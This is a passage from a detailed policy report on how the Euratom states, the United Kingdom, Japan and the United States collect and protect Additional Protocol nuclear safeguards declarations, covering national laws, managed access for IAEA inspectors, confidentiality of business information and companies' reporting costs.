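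Under a literal reading of Article 2(a)(i), nobody is obliged to declare some research funded by EU grants. The article covers research funded by "the State concerned", and the Commission is not a state. The annex makes the Community act like one for its Joint Research Centre, but does not mention grants to universities. This leaves a gap for projects on reactor design, conversion or fuel fabrication, unless the national government has specifically authorised them or controls them. It makes little difference for reprocessing research, because the host government must still make a reasonable effort to report it. States may well declare EU-funded projects anyway, and the gap would be easy to close because the funding body already has the details.

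If the engineers later use a few grams of uranium instead of stand-in materials, the project moves from the national research declaration to the Commission's accounts. A university with both kinds of project may therefore have to report to two authorities. The 2025 regulation allows a member state and the Commission to group small holders like this one into a single "national location outside facilities", and the whole group may count as one site.

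### What changed in 2025

The Commission adopted Regulation 2025/974 on 26 May 2025, after the Council approved the draft in February. The regulation was published on 16 June and came into force on 6 July, replacing Regulation 302/2005 (European Commission, 2025). An evaluation completed in 2022 had found that the old regulation worked but was becoming less effective as technology and the nuclear industry changed.

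The new annexes start on two dates, which VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, sets out in its list of applicable law.

| Annexes | Subject | New version applies from |
|---|---|---|
| I, II, XI, XVI | Technical questionnaires, site description, programme of activities, exchange of supplier countries' conditions | 16 December 2025 |
| III to X | Material accounts, advance notices of shipments, ore reports, requests for less frequent reporting, inventory lists | 16 October 2028 |
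| XII to XV | Waste processing, shipments and changes of location | 16 October 2028 |

The corresponding annexes of the old regulation stay in use until October 2028, so an operator describes its site on a new form but reports movements of conditioned waste on an old one. The site update due by 1 April 2026 was the first under the new Annex II. The long delay for the accounting annexes is probably due to the work of changing software that operators use every month.

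The main change for Additional Protocol purposes is that site descriptions, waste notices and yearly waste reports must now go to the Commission electronically. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) describes the site provision as otherwise unchanged, except for a new duty to answer requests for more information.

The number of technical questionnaires grew from nine to fifteen. The new ones cover geological repositories and plants that encapsulate spent fuel, which had no form under the 2005 regulation, as well as small holders and mines. Operators of new reactors and other large installations must send a preliminary declaration as soon as they have settled the main design options, so that the Commission can plan its cameras and seals before construction starts. These changes give the Commission better information about nuclear material, but not about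 research or manufacturing that involves none.

The Commission's 2023 proposal would have extended the regulation to people who hold or trade items other than nuclear material, where a cooperation agreement with a non-EU country covers those items. The Commission would then have received direct reports on some equipment, a subject that the protocol leaves to the states. The adopted regulation expressly excludes such items.

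The Commission similarly limited its consultation on the reform to groups that the regulation directly affected, and heard from 85 operators and 23 national authorities in 26 member states. These groups did not include graphite makers or universities without nuclear material. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that operators and the Commission understand each other, but it provides almost no evidence of how well governments find the companies that report under national law.

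Operators will also get the guidance in stages. The Council of the European Union's *Statement by the Council and the Commission* (2025) keeps the December 2005 guidelines in use until the Commission adopts new ones, which the Commission promises to do before the main accounting annexes apply. The promise doesn't cover the site description, so a site representative could have had to fill in the 2025 form using guidelines written for the previous one. The guidelines are not binding, but the Council and the Commission agree that an operator who follows them complies with the provisions they explain.

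### What the United Kingdom had to rebuild

When Britain took the Community out of the arrangement, it lost the Community's help with part of its declaration. The UK Government's *Protocol Additional* (2005), the text that Britain signed with Euratom and the IAEA in 1998, had split the work in much the same way. Britain declared research, manufacturing, equipment exports and ten-year plans, while the Community declared mines, trade in impure uranium and thorium, and exempted material. They shared the declaration on waste.

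The UK's protocol required less than the one for non-nuclear-weapon states. It did not require a description of every building on a site, and most items had to be declared only if they had some link with a non-nuclear-weapon state. A British zirconium tube maker that sold only to British reactors, for example, had nothing to declare.

Britain needed a new treaty when it left Euratom, because Euratom was a party to the old one. Britain signed a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol with the IAEA on 7 June 2018. Both entered into force at 23:00 GMT on 31 December 2020 (midnight in Brussels), according to a later agreement between Britain and Euratom published by the Council of the European Union.

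The Euratom regulation had applied directly to British plants, so when Britain left Euratom it lost both the legal duty on operators to keep accounts and the office that received them. A British authority had to take over the monthly reports, the yearly stocktaking and the inspections from the Commission, and domestic law had to oblige operators to cooperate. The Community's three items in the protocol added little by comparison, since most of them come from the same accounts.

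When Britain left Euratom, it already had a way of asking universities and manufacturers about work that doesn't involve nuclear material, because it had been responsible for that since 2004. An EU country that left today would be in a similar position unless it had signed a side letter. In that case, it might have to start from nothing for work both with and without nuclear material.

### Overlaps and gaps

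The divided system works best where both authorities have reason to check the same site. A government that wanted to hide material at a fuel plant would also have to deceive the Commission with false accounts, and the Commission receives monthly reports from the operator and sends its own inspectors. It can share what it learns with the IAEA, subject to the EU's secrecy rules. The United States has no equivalent body outside its national government.

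An operator must notify the Commission 200 days before it reprocesses conditioned waste, and the IAEA must receive a declaration 180 days before. This leaves the Commission and the state 20 days to prepare it. Nuclear material accounting rules already require the operator's notice, so an operator who forgets about the Additional Protocol must still give it.

When the Commission and a government both report on the same subject, their declarations can also contradict each other. The centrifuge workshop on the fuel company's grounds has to appear in the site description, which goes through the Commission and relies on what the landlord's representative found out by April. It also has to appear in the manufacturing declaration, which the government sends by itself and bases on what the tenant told a ministry. If one declaration says that the workshop assembles centrifuges and the other says that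 it stores spare parts, the IAEA has to resolve the inconsistency, perhaps with a visit. The protocol gives the state, and "as appropriate" the Community, a chance to explain first. Neither can explain the inconsistency properly without the other's file, but the protocol doesn't require them to compare drafts. It only enlarges an existing liaison committee so that the states can attend.

The Commission's involvement helps least with an organization that has no nuclear material and no connection to a site. The Commission has no accounts that would reveal a graphite works or a private enrichment laboratory, so it provides no second check. Whether such a place is declared depends on one national law and the people who apply it, and there are 26 sets of these. A weak national system is also harder to notice from outside than it would be in a country that prepared the whole declaration itself,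 because the Commission's part will still arrive on time and look thorough.

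## How Japan collects declarations

At Japan's suggestion, officials, plant operators and the IAEA held trials of the Additional Protocol from March 1998 to December 1999, before Japan had to comply with it. In 1999 Japan amended its nuclear law so that it could collect the information the protocol requires. Japan's protocol entered into force on 16 December 1999, nine years before the American one. Japan was the first country with nuclear power reactors to conclude an additional protocol.

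### The trials and the first declaration

Ogawa, an official of the Japanese safeguards office, reports in a short paper, *Implementation of the Additional Protocol in Japan*, that the trials took place at two nuclear research centres, the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute's establishment at Tokai and the Japan Nuclear Fuel Cycle Development Institute's engineering centre at Oarai. Their main purpose was to gain experience of complementary access. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which now runs Japanese safeguards, describes the results in general terms in its official overview, *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019): the trials helped the participants agree on what the protocol required, work out procedures for visits and identify the information that managed access would have to cover. The IAEA's own report on the trials came out in September 2000, three months after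 Japan's first declaration.

Tokai and Oarai were sensible places to practise visits because both were large centres where inspectors would have to move between many kinds of work. But their staff already dealt with nuclear regulators. Trials there could not test how the government would find a manufacturer that had no nuclear material, or how it would handle reports from the whole country.

Japan sent its first declaration in mid-June 2000, at the end of the 180 days that the protocol allows. The declaration described 4,885 buildings on 151 sites. Operators had supplied the information in Japanese, and Ogawa reports that the English translation contained many errors because of the volume of text and the tight deadline.

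The IAEA then compared the declaration with published sources and asked Japan to clarify what it found. Sometimes the Japanese government did not know about the published information. This is more serious than a bad translation because officials may have missed something they should have declared. But the IAEA may also just have found a paper on work that nobody needed to declare. Ogawa does not say how often either happened.

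### What the law requires

Japan put most of its protocol duties into the Reactor Regulation Act, a 1957 law that also covers nuclear safety. The English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Regulation of Nuclear Source Material, Nuclear Fuel Material* (1957), includes amendments up to 2019. The Act has separate rules for people who use "international controlled material" and people who do not.

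Article 2(12) defines controlled material as nuclear material, reactors, and other material or equipment that Japan must control under its safeguards agreement or its nuclear cooperation agreements with other countries. The definition expressly excludes the Additional Protocol, so equipment does not become controlled material just because the protocol lists it.

Anyone who wants to use controlled material needs permission from the Nuclear Regulation Authority under Article 61-3. The applicant must state the purpose and method of use, the type and amount of material, the place and the expected period. Companies with a licence for a reactor or fuel plant do not need this permission for their licensed work, but they must tell the Authority in advance what they will use and how much. Users must keep records under Article 61-7, and most also need the Authority's approval for their accounting rules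 under Article 61-8. Article 61-8-2 subjects them to periodic inspections. These requirements serve the older safeguards agreement, and the Authority would need them even without the protocol.

For manufacturers without controlled material, the important provision is Article 61-9-4. It applies to "internationally-specified activities", which Article 2(14) defines as the activities listed in Annex I of the protocol. Anyone who carries out one of these activities must notify the Authority within thirty days of starting. The notification includes:

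- the person's or company's name and address
- the type of activity
- its scale and a general outline
- the place
- the expected period

The manufacturer must report any change in these details within thirty days and tell the Authority when it has finished all the listed work. If the company goes bankrupt, the trustee must notify the Authority, and if an individual manufacturer dies, the heir must do so.

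A Japanese company that starts making rotor tubes on 1 September must notify the Authority by about the end of the month, whereas a US company that started on the same day would not have to report until 31 January. The IAEA would normally learn of both in the following May, but the Japanese government would have several more months than the US government to ask the company about its work and correct mistakes.

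Article 61-9-4 does not apply if the work uses controlled material. For example, a company that builds flasks for spent fuel and shields them with depleted uranium would presumably already be in the permission system. This exception spares such companies a second notification, but the Authority then has to find their Annex I work in files kept mainly for accounting.

The definition in Article 2(14) copies the treaty's list exactly, so there is no gap between what manufacturers must notify and what the state must declare. But a metalworking company cannot tell from the Act alone whether it has to notify. It must consult the annex of an international agreement it may never have heard of.

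Research is harder to fit into this scheme because Annex I lists only manufacturing and construction. Article 61-9-4 does not require a notification from a university developing a reprocessing method with non-radioactive stand-ins. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the government uses the Act and its regulations to collect some of the information for its declarations, and gathers the rest from its ministries and open sources. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) provide the information on research that involves no nuclear material.

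This should work reasonably well for research the two ministries fund, since they have the grant files. It is less likely to find a private company's enrichment laboratory, which is the difficulty Japan raised during the negotiations. In describing the ministries' role, the Authority mentions Article 2.a.(i), on state-linked research, but not the article on private research.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority's regulations, which changed recently, set out the details of reporting. The Authority told operators that the transition to a completely revised regulation on controlled material would end on 30 September 2026 (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2026).

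### From a laboratory to the IAEA

The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which the government created after the Fukushima accident, took over responsibility for safeguards from MEXT in April 2013. Its safeguards office prepares the material accounts and most of the protocol declaration, with technical help from the Nuclear Material Control Center, a mostly government-funded foundation. The Foreign Ministry sends the accounts and the declaration to the IAEA.

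| Information | Used for | Who supplies it | Route to the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks and movements of nuclear material | Material accounts | Users of the material | Authority, Center, Authority, Foreign Ministry |
| Buildings on sites | Protocol declaration | Site operators | Authority, Center, Authority, Foreign Ministry |
| Annex I manufacturing without controlled material | Protocol declaration | Manufacturers | Authority, Center, Authority, Foreign Ministry |
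| State-linked research without nuclear material | Protocol declaration | METI and MEXT | Authority, Center, Authority, Foreign Ministry |
| Trade in Annex II equipment and material | Protocol declaration | METI | Foreign Ministry |

If a university's chemical engineers have a MEXT grant for reprocessing research, MEXT tells the Authority about the project, and the Authority forwards the information to the Center. The Center checks that the entry is in the right form and consistent with other descriptions, then translates it into English. The Authority then submits it through the Foreign Ministry. Someone may still have to ask the university which building the engineers are using.

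If the same university also uses a few grams of a uranium compound to stain samples for its electron microscope, it needs permission for the uranium and reports on it twice a year. These reports are part of the material accounts and contain no information about the reprocessing project.

The Center handles accounting reports and Protocol information differently. It can check an accounting report against the facility's previous reports and those of other facilities, since a shipment from one plant should appear as a receipt at another. The Nuclear Material Control Center's *令和６年度 保障措置業務委託費（保障措置に関する情報処理業務）事業* (2025), a report on its data processing for the government, also describes statistical work on measurement errors and on differences between recorded and measured stocks. Protocol information goes into the database but is not part of this analysis. The Center has no second set of figures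 to compare with a paragraph about a research project, so it has to look for missing details and contradictions, such as a building that appears in a description but not on the site map.

The Center also writes guidance for operators, based on problems in earlier declarations. The Nuclear Regulation Authority explains that operators need the guidance because protocol declarations are more qualitative than nuclear material accounts.

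The 1999 amendment let the government delegate inspections of nuclear material to a designated organization, and the Nuclear Material Control Center began carrying them out in January 2000, in addition to its other work. When the IAEA makes a complementary access visit, officials from the Authority and the Foreign Ministry go with the inspectors.

Declarations usually pass through the Authority and then the Foreign Ministry, but METI's trade declarations skip the Authority. A company that makes and exports centrifuge parts can therefore appear in two declarations, one based on its notification to the Authority and the other on METI's record of its exports. If the two do not match, the IAEA may ask questions, as with the centrifuge workshop in the Euratom system.

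Japan also addressed the problem of officials missing published information. With the Center's help, the safeguards office now sends the IAEA English abstracts of relevant news articles every week and of academic and scientific articles every month, and provides full translations on request. The protocol does not require the abstracts, but they make the IAEA less likely to learn something from the Japanese press that the Japanese government does not know. They also give officials a reason to read the literature, although officials can't find a company this way if it publishes nothing.

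### What the figures count

Most of the safeguards figures the Authority publishes each year concern nuclear material. The report for 2025, the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *我が国における令和７年（２０２５年）の保障措置活動の実施結果及び国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026), counts 2,177 users of controlled material, who filed 4,958 accounting reports. Neither figure is the number of protocol reporters. Of these users, 1,877 hold only small amounts for non-nuclear purposes, at most 300 grams of natural or depleted uranium or 900 grams of thorium. They filed 3,750 of the reports, about two each.

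The report does not give how many manufacturers made a notification under Article 61-9-4, or how many research projects, sites or buildings Japan declared. It states only that the Authority sent the IAEA the protocol information through the Foreign Ministry. The June 2000 figures of 4,885 buildings and 151 sites are still the best indication of the size of a Japanese declaration, but they are more than twenty-six years old. Japan has since closed some plants and built others, so the current total could be quite different.

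The figures for complementary access are better.

| Period | Visits |
|---|---|
| November 2000 to March 2001 | 8 |
| November 2000 to December 2018 | 455 |
| 2019 | 24 |
| 2024 | 25 |
| 2025 | 25 |

The long-run average is also about 25 visits a year. The visits take up little of the Authority's time. In 2025 its staff spent 40 person-days on them, not counting Foreign Ministry officials' time, while the Authority and the Center together spent 1,954 person-days inspecting nuclear material.

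Nine in ten of the visits up to 2018 came under the provision that lets the IAEA check sites, mines and similar places for undeclared activity. The other visits, about 45 in eighteen years, were for all other purposes, including questions about declared research or manufacturing outside a site. A university laboratory or rotor factory in Japan therefore had a small chance of being inspected, although some site visits were to universities.

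Such a visit needs more preparation because, as the Nuclear Regulation Authority found, the people involved are less familiar with safeguards and need instruction beforehand. These visits followed questions from the IAEA, so the Authority recommends warning anyone who receives a question that an inspector may come later. Ogawa had similarly concluded from the first eight visits that it was important to explain the process to operators in detail. Evidently, not all operators across the country had received such an explanation during the trials.

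### What Japan gained from the broader conclusion

In June 2004 the IAEA's secretariat reported to the Board of Governors that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful activities during 2003. This is known as the broader conclusion, and the IAEA draws it only when it finds no sign that declared nuclear material has been diverted and no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country. The IAEA has drawn the same conclusion for Japan every year since.

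The practical benefit was integrated safeguards, a new inspection regime in which the IAEA chooses the most efficient combination of its powers under the safeguards agreement and the protocol. Japan was the first country with extensive nuclear activities to get this regime. The IAEA started applying it there in September 2004 and extended it in stages.

| Year | Facilities brought under integrated safeguards |
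|---|---|
| 2004 | Power reactors without plutonium-bearing fuel, research reactors, spent fuel stores |
| 2005 | Power reactors with plutonium-bearing fuel, uranium fuel fabrication plants |
| 2008 | Rokkasho reprocessing plant |
| 2011 | Small facilities and other small holders |

It also developed separate arrangements for whole sites, beginning in 2008 with the one that includes the Tokai reprocessing plant.

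The Nuclear Regulation Authority says that integrated safeguards reduced the IAEA's work in the field, especially at ordinary power reactors and uranium fuel plants. Operators presumably had fewer inspections to host. In return, they had to be ready for random inspections at short notice. The IAEA and Japan held rehearsals before the new regime started. But Japan still accounts for over 20% of the IAEA's inspection person-days worldwide, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *保障措置実施に係る事業者連絡会* (2026), a briefing for operators.

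Companies and universities without nuclear material gained little from the reduction in routine inspections, because they had never had any. Yet they had to supply some of the information on which the second finding relied. A government that wants their cooperation cannot offer them the reduced inspections it can offer a reactor operator.

Declarations were necessary for the IAEA's broader conclusion for 2025, which it did not draw about any of the 44 countries that had full safeguards agreements but no protocol. But a protocol is not enough by itself. Of the 138 countries that had both, the IAEA drew the conclusion for 75 and was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material or activity in the other 63.

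It is much harder to tell how much the quality of Japan's declarations mattered to the IAEA's conclusion. The first declaration contained many translation errors, but the IAEA still reached its conclusion four years later. In between, Japan answered the IAEA's questions, prepared further declarations and let inspectors visit the places they asked to see. The IAEA also had Japan's material accounts, its own inspection results and information from open sources. Most plausibly, a reasonably complete declaration, promptly corrected, gave the IAEA something to check against the other evidence. No available comparison shows what would have happened with a worse declaration.

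After the 2011 Fukushima accident, inspectors could not reach the nuclear material in three damaged reactors, so they could not check the operator's accounts in the usual way. The IAEA installed cameras and radiation monitors to detect any removal of the material, and made short-notice visits to confirm that work on the site matched what the operator had declared. Japan kept its broader conclusion throughout, so at a known site other monitoring could make up for accounts that inspectors could not check.

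## How business and research secrets are protected

Governments worried about commercial secrets long before the Additional Protocol existed. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the United States made its 1967 safeguards offer partly to ease other countries' fears that safeguards would put proprietary information at risk.

The protocol gave companies more reason to worry about their secrets because it covers research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. A competitor might learn far more from walking through a centrifuge workshop than from reading a power station's uranium accounts. President Bush assured the Senate in 2002 that the protocol would let the United States protect "proprietary or commercially sensitive information". Joe and Hoiland found that some researchers at Idaho National Laboratory were not convinced.

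The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited public comments on its report forms in August 2023 and received none. The lack of comments is only weak evidence that companies are satisfied, because few organisations file reports and a company with a complaint about secrecy might not respond to a notice about paperwork.

### What the forms leave out

The first protection is that companies and universities have to report little information, so the government doesn't receive designs that it could leak.

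| Who reports | What the report contains | What the form does not ask for |
|---|---|---|
| University developing a solvent process for reprocessing spent fuel | The aim of the project, its stage (laboratory experiments on non-radioactive stand-ins) and the building | The solvent's composition, test results, equipment designs |
| Maker of zirconium tubes | Name and address, a brief description of the work, capacity of 400 tonnes a year, 260 tonnes made in 2025 | The manufacturing process, drawings, customers, prices |

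The university reveals little beyond the project's existence, which its funder may already have announced. A private laboratory may want to keep even a project's existence secret, but a start-up working on uranium enrichment without publicity still has to report the work and its location.

The tube maker discloses more than the official description suggests. BIS assures companies that they report only the location and scale of manufacturing operations, "without details". But the same document lists estimated capacity and actual production among the things a manufacturer must report. Anyone with both figures could work out that this plant was running at 65% of capacity, which would help a customer negotiate a lower price. Export reports can reveal even more, because they state where in the receiving country the buyer intends to use the goods. If only one plant there could use them, a reader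 could identify the customer.

The IAEA can ask for clarification after receiving a short first report. The United States has told the IAEA that it expects such questions to be only about whether the information on civil activities is complete, correct and consistent. If the IAEA asked about the purpose of the solvent project, the university would have to explain it more fully, but it could reasonably object to handing over test results.

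### In government hands

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records, but Section 8131 of the U.S. Code exempts everything the government receives under the Additional Protocol. A company does not have to mark sensitive passages or prove that disclosure would harm it. The equivalent law for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the U.S. Code's *Freedom of Information Act exemption for certain Convention information*, is narrower. It protects only confidential business information and lists exceptions, including one for committees of Congress.

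The nuclear exemption applies only to requests under the federal Act, so it may not protect a public university's own copy of a report from a request under the state's open-records law. It also cannot prevent an official from publishing something by mistake, as happened five months after companies' first reports were due.

On 5 May 2009, President Obama sent Congress a draft of the first US declaration, as the implementing statute required. *Government Accidently Posts Sensitive Nuclear Documents Online* (Hoover, 2009) reports that his letter described the document as sensitive and exempt from disclosure. The Government Printing Office (GPO) published all 266 pages on its website two days later, according to the date in *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), an investigation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. PBS (2009) reported that the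 GPO removed the document in early June and decided not to restore it after consulting the White House and Congress.

The document's markings probably contributed to its publication. The GPO Inspector General found that the president's letter gave the IAEA's classification, "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", but added that the United States regarded the information as "Sensitive but Unclassified". The papers also came with an order that they were "to be printed". GAO concluded that all the agencies and offices that prepared or published the draft shared some responsibility, and that they lacked clear common guidance. NRC (2010) told the Senate that it agreed with the auditors' recommendations and expected them to improve the marking and handling of future drafts.

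People disagreed about how much the leak mattered. The Washington Times (2009) quoted Senator Christopher Bond, the vice chairman of the intelligence committee, as saying that the document revealed "a virtual treasure map". But the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *GAO* that publication had had no adverse consequences, and found it surprising that the auditors still wanted strict new procedures to keep such information secret.

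The auditors were asked to assess the effect on national security, so their findings do not show whether any company was harmed. A firm whose plans appeared in the draft would have wanted to know whether a competitor had downloaded it. The leak is also not evidence of how well the IAEA keeps secrets, because the United States had not yet submitted the declaration. It does show that a legal exemption from disclosure protects a document only if the people holding it handle it properly. Later changes to the declaration also go to Congress first, so they could leak the same way.

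The European rules fit state secrets better than business secrets. In its memorandum on the new Euratom regulation, the European Commission wrote that two older measures would continue to apply to information that the parties acquire while implementing the regulation. The first, Regulation No 3 of 1958, set up security grades for Euratom information whose release could harm a member state's defence interests. The second, Decision 2015/444, governs how the Commission handles EU classified information. A plant's uranium accounts might well qualify for protection under these measures, but it is less clear that a tube maker's production figures would. The Commission did cite the sensitivity of safeguards information as one reason for not holding a public consultation on the reform.

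These rules also do not apply to every report. When a European university or rotor maker reports to its national government, protection of the information depends on that country's secrecy and open-records laws, so it may differ among the 26 states. In a side-letter state, the Commission may also handle the information, and a company would then have to check both sets of rules.

Japan relies on a general duty of secrecy in the National Public Service Act, which forbids civil servants to disclose secrets they learn at work, even after they leave. Japan's information disclosure law lets agencies withhold information about a company if its release would be likely to harm the company's competitive position or other legitimate interests. A Japanese official who receives a disclosure request may therefore have to judge the likely harm, whereas an American official can rely on the blanket exemption.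 Staff at the Nuclear Material Control Center work for a foundation, so their duty of secrecy has to come from another law or from the Center's contract with the government.

### At the IAEA

Article 15 of the protocol requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The regime must include general principles for handling such information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for dealing with actual or alleged breaches. The IAEA's founding Statute separately forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their official duties.

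The IAEA's Board of Governors approves the agency's rules for protecting confidential information and reviews them periodically. This gives governments some control over the rules, but companies have no seat on the Board, so a company worried about secrecy has to persuade its own government to raise the matter.

Governments can also reject individual inspectors. Under Article 11, the United States has three months to reject an inspector after the IAEA notifies it of the Board's approval, and it can withdraw its acceptance later. American law bars inspectors who are nationals of countries that the State Department has designated as supporters of terrorism. A graphite maker might worry more about an inspector from a country with a rival graphite industry. The company can't veto an inspector, but it could ask BIS to pass on its concern.

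If the IAEA leaked the tube maker's figures, the company's remedy would be uncertain. The protocol is an agreement between the United States and the IAEA, so the US government would probably complain first, under the breach procedures. BIS says that the IAEA and its employees "may be subject to legal process" after an unauthorized disclosure, and that the IAEA can withdraw an inspector's immunity in cases of abuse, but it does not mention compensation. International officials normally have immunity from lawsuits over their official work, so the company would probably need the IAEA's consent to sue an inspector. It would also have to prove who leaked the information, which several government agencies would have held as well.

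A successful lawsuit could not undo the disclosure of a trade secret, so for most companies the limits on what they report matter more than any legal remedy.

### What inspectors can see and take away

Information is harder to control during a visit than on a form, because an inspector who comes to look at one machine may walk past others. To address this, the protocol requires the IAEA to arrange managed access if the government asks for it.

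The United States and the IAEA have agreed on a list of possible measures:

- removing sensitive papers from offices
- covering displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- logging off computers and turning off devices that display data
- restricting instruments and environmental sampling to the purpose of the visit
- in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into certain parts of the location

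The government can choose to tell the IAEA in advance which places may need managed access. Under *Subsidiary arrangements* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company can also ask the US government to negotiate an arrangement with the IAEA for its own location. Few companies are likely to think this worth the effort for a visit that may never happen, but it would make most sense for one that expects repeated questions.

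The Code of Federal Regulations' *Complementary Access* (2008) sets out how a visit to a location under BIS rules should go. A Commerce Department official leads a Host Team, which stays with the inspectors throughout. BIS can send an advance team to help the company prepare, free of charge, though it may not have time when the IAEA gives only 24 hours' notice. The visit opens with a briefing of up to an hour, in which the company can introduce its staff, show a map and propose a plan for the visit. A well-prepared company can suggest a route that answers the IAEA's question without passing its most sensitive equipment.

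The Host Team Leader decides what the inspectors may see, after consulting the company. Depending on the type of location, they may look around, use radiation detectors, take measurements and examine relevant records. Seven kinds of record are normally closed to them:

- financial data, except production data
- sales and marketing data, except shipment data
- pricing data
- personnel data
- patent data
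- data kept to comply with environmental or workplace health and safety rules
- research data, unless the organisation reported them on one of the two research forms

The Host Team Leader can open these records if doing so is appropriate and necessary for the purpose of the visit, but must hear from the company first.

The exception for reported research could surprise a university, because any organization that receives inspectors must be ready to show them all the supporting documents used to prepare its reports. If the chemical engineers used their laboratory notebooks to write their report, the notebooks might count as supporting documents. Working from a short project summary and keeping it on file would be safer, provided the summary is accurate and complete enough to support the report.

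Inspectors may not remove or transmit any document, photograph or sample without the Host Team's prior consent. Because inspectors can still remember what they see, covering a machine protects it better than restricting photographs. The IAEA must report its activities to the United States within 60 days and its findings within 30 days of reaching them. BIS passes the results on to the company as far as practicable.

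Under Article 7 of the model protocol, managed access must not prevent IAEA inspectors from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is at the location. If a cover over a machine defeats the purpose of the visit, the Host Team must make every reasonable effort to find another way. It might, for example, let an inspector measure the machine without seeing its controls. This is harder when the company wants to hide the same information the inspector needs, which could be the dimensions of a rotor in a centrifuge workshop.

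### Consent and warrants

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches, and a treaty does not remove that protection. The implementing statute therefore requires the government to ask for consent before it takes inspectors into a private location. Under section 8123 of the US Code, the person in charge may refuse "for any reason or no reason".

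1. The IAEA notifies the US government at least 24 hours before its inspectors arrive.
2. BIS sends the company a written notice as soon as possible. It states the purpose of the visit, why the IAEA chose the location, what the inspectors will do, when they will come and who they are.
3. The company has four hours to say whether it consents.
4. If it refuses or does not answer, BIS seeks an administrative warrant from a federal judge.
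5. The judge must promptly issue the warrant if the government submits a sworn statement covering the points that the statute requires.

Even if BIS forwards the notice at once, it has only about twenty hours to get a warrant before the inspectors could arrive. The statute helps by letting the judge hear only the government, unless the government asks for a different procedure, so the company may have no chance to argue its case before the judge decides. The sworn statement must list the areas, items and documents involved and limit the inspectors to activities that the protocol allows. A company that refuses consent may still get a more precise account of what the inspectors can do.

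The government must also show a proper basis for choosing the location, such as a reasonable general plan with specific, neutral criteria. This could work for uranium mines, which the IAEA may visit selectively without suspecting anything. Otherwise, the government needs probable cause, based on specific evidence, to believe that required information is wrong or incomplete and that the location contains evidence of this.

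A visit to a university laboratory would normally depend on the second basis, because the IAEA can go there only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. If the question came from a published paper that contradicts the university's report, the government could show the paper to the judge. But the IAEA might have relied on information it did not want to share. The statute does not specify whether an unexplained question from the IAEA is enough, and a cautious judge could decide it is not.

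The United States would not necessarily breach the protocol if it failed to get a warrant for such a laboratory, because it could still try to satisfy the IAEA by other means. For example, BIS could offer documents or ask a neighbour to let the inspectors onto adjacent land.

The rule on consent has one exception. For visits at two hours' notice or less on a site where inspectors are already working, the government may enter without consent or a warrant, to the extent that the Fourth Amendment allows. This leaves the courts to decide what the amendment allows. The exception does not affect universities or factories that are not on a nuclear site.

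Section 8124 makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse or obstruct an authorized visit, which seems to contradict the right to refuse consent. The two provisions are consistent if the offence applies only once the government has a warrant or some other legal right to enter. A company could then refuse consent and insist on a warrant, but it could not block the visit after a judge had issued one.

### Keeping other regulators out

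A factory owner might have nothing to hide from the IAEA and still not want federal officials to see a leaking drum or an unguarded machine. Section 8121 of the U.S. Code deals with this by barring employees of three agencies from visits to privately owned or operated locations:

- the Environmental Protection Agency
- the Mine Safety and Health Administration
- the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety rules

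The section also requires the government to send no more of its own representatives than necessary, so that fewer outsiders see the premises.

The rule is looser for federal facilities, where officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may accompany the inspectors. But BIS says these officials may not use the visit to carry out their own inspection or issue fines.

Companies must still comply with safety law. The inspectors and the Host Team have to follow the site's safety rules, and the three agencies can conduct their ordinary inspections on another day. The statute does not say what a Commerce Department official who notices a serious hazard should do. Section 8131 would keep the official's notes from being released under the Freedom of Information Act, but it does not expressly forbid the official from calling the safety agency.

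## What reporting costs companies, universities and governments

American companies and universities spend very little on Additional Protocol reports, at least by the government's estimate. In its 2021 proposal for electronic filing, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the work takes 920.3 hours a year and costs $42,729, or about $427 for each of roughly 100 organisations. The estimate contains errors and leaves out some costs, but no plausible correction would make reporting expensive for a typical organisation. The government spends far more on the system than the companies do.

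### How BIS calculates the hours

A US agency that requires people to fill in a form has to estimate how long they will spend on it, a figure known as burden hours. BIS multiplies the number of forms of each type by an average time. The averages come from a survey BIS carried out before reporting began. It sent draft forms to nine companies and organisations, and seven replied, though not about every form. Their estimates for the certification form ranged from 10 minutes to an hour and averaged 23 minutes. Only two gave a time for the research forms, four hours and eight hours, so BIS uses six.

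By this method, the invented university with a reprocessing project would need about seven hours for its first report: six to describe the research, and a little over one for the certification and contact details. BIS values each hour at $38.08, the pay of an experienced federal employee, and adds 20% for overhead, so the report would cost about $329. BIS also estimates that storing supporting documents costs $675 a year nationwide, assuming that each report needs 25 pages, which take up 0.15 square feet of office space.

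The Bureau of Industry and Security broke the forms down by type in its 2023 supporting statement.

| Form | Minutes per form | Commerce locations | NRC locations | NRC sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | 22.8 | 14 | 18 | 11 |
| Contact details | 48.6 | 37 | 26 | 11 |
| Research with government involvement | 360 | 30 | 9 | 3 |
| Research without government involvement | 360 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
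| Manufacturing | 143 (74 for sites) | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Uranium hard-rock mines | 74 | 16 | 0 | No such form |
| Concentration plants | 74 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Holdings of impure uranium and thorium | 90 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Buildings | 360 | No such form | No such form | 74 |
| Continuation sheet | 22.8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| **Total forms** | | **115** | **85** | **108** |
| **Total hours** | | **269.5** | **120.7** | **530.1** |

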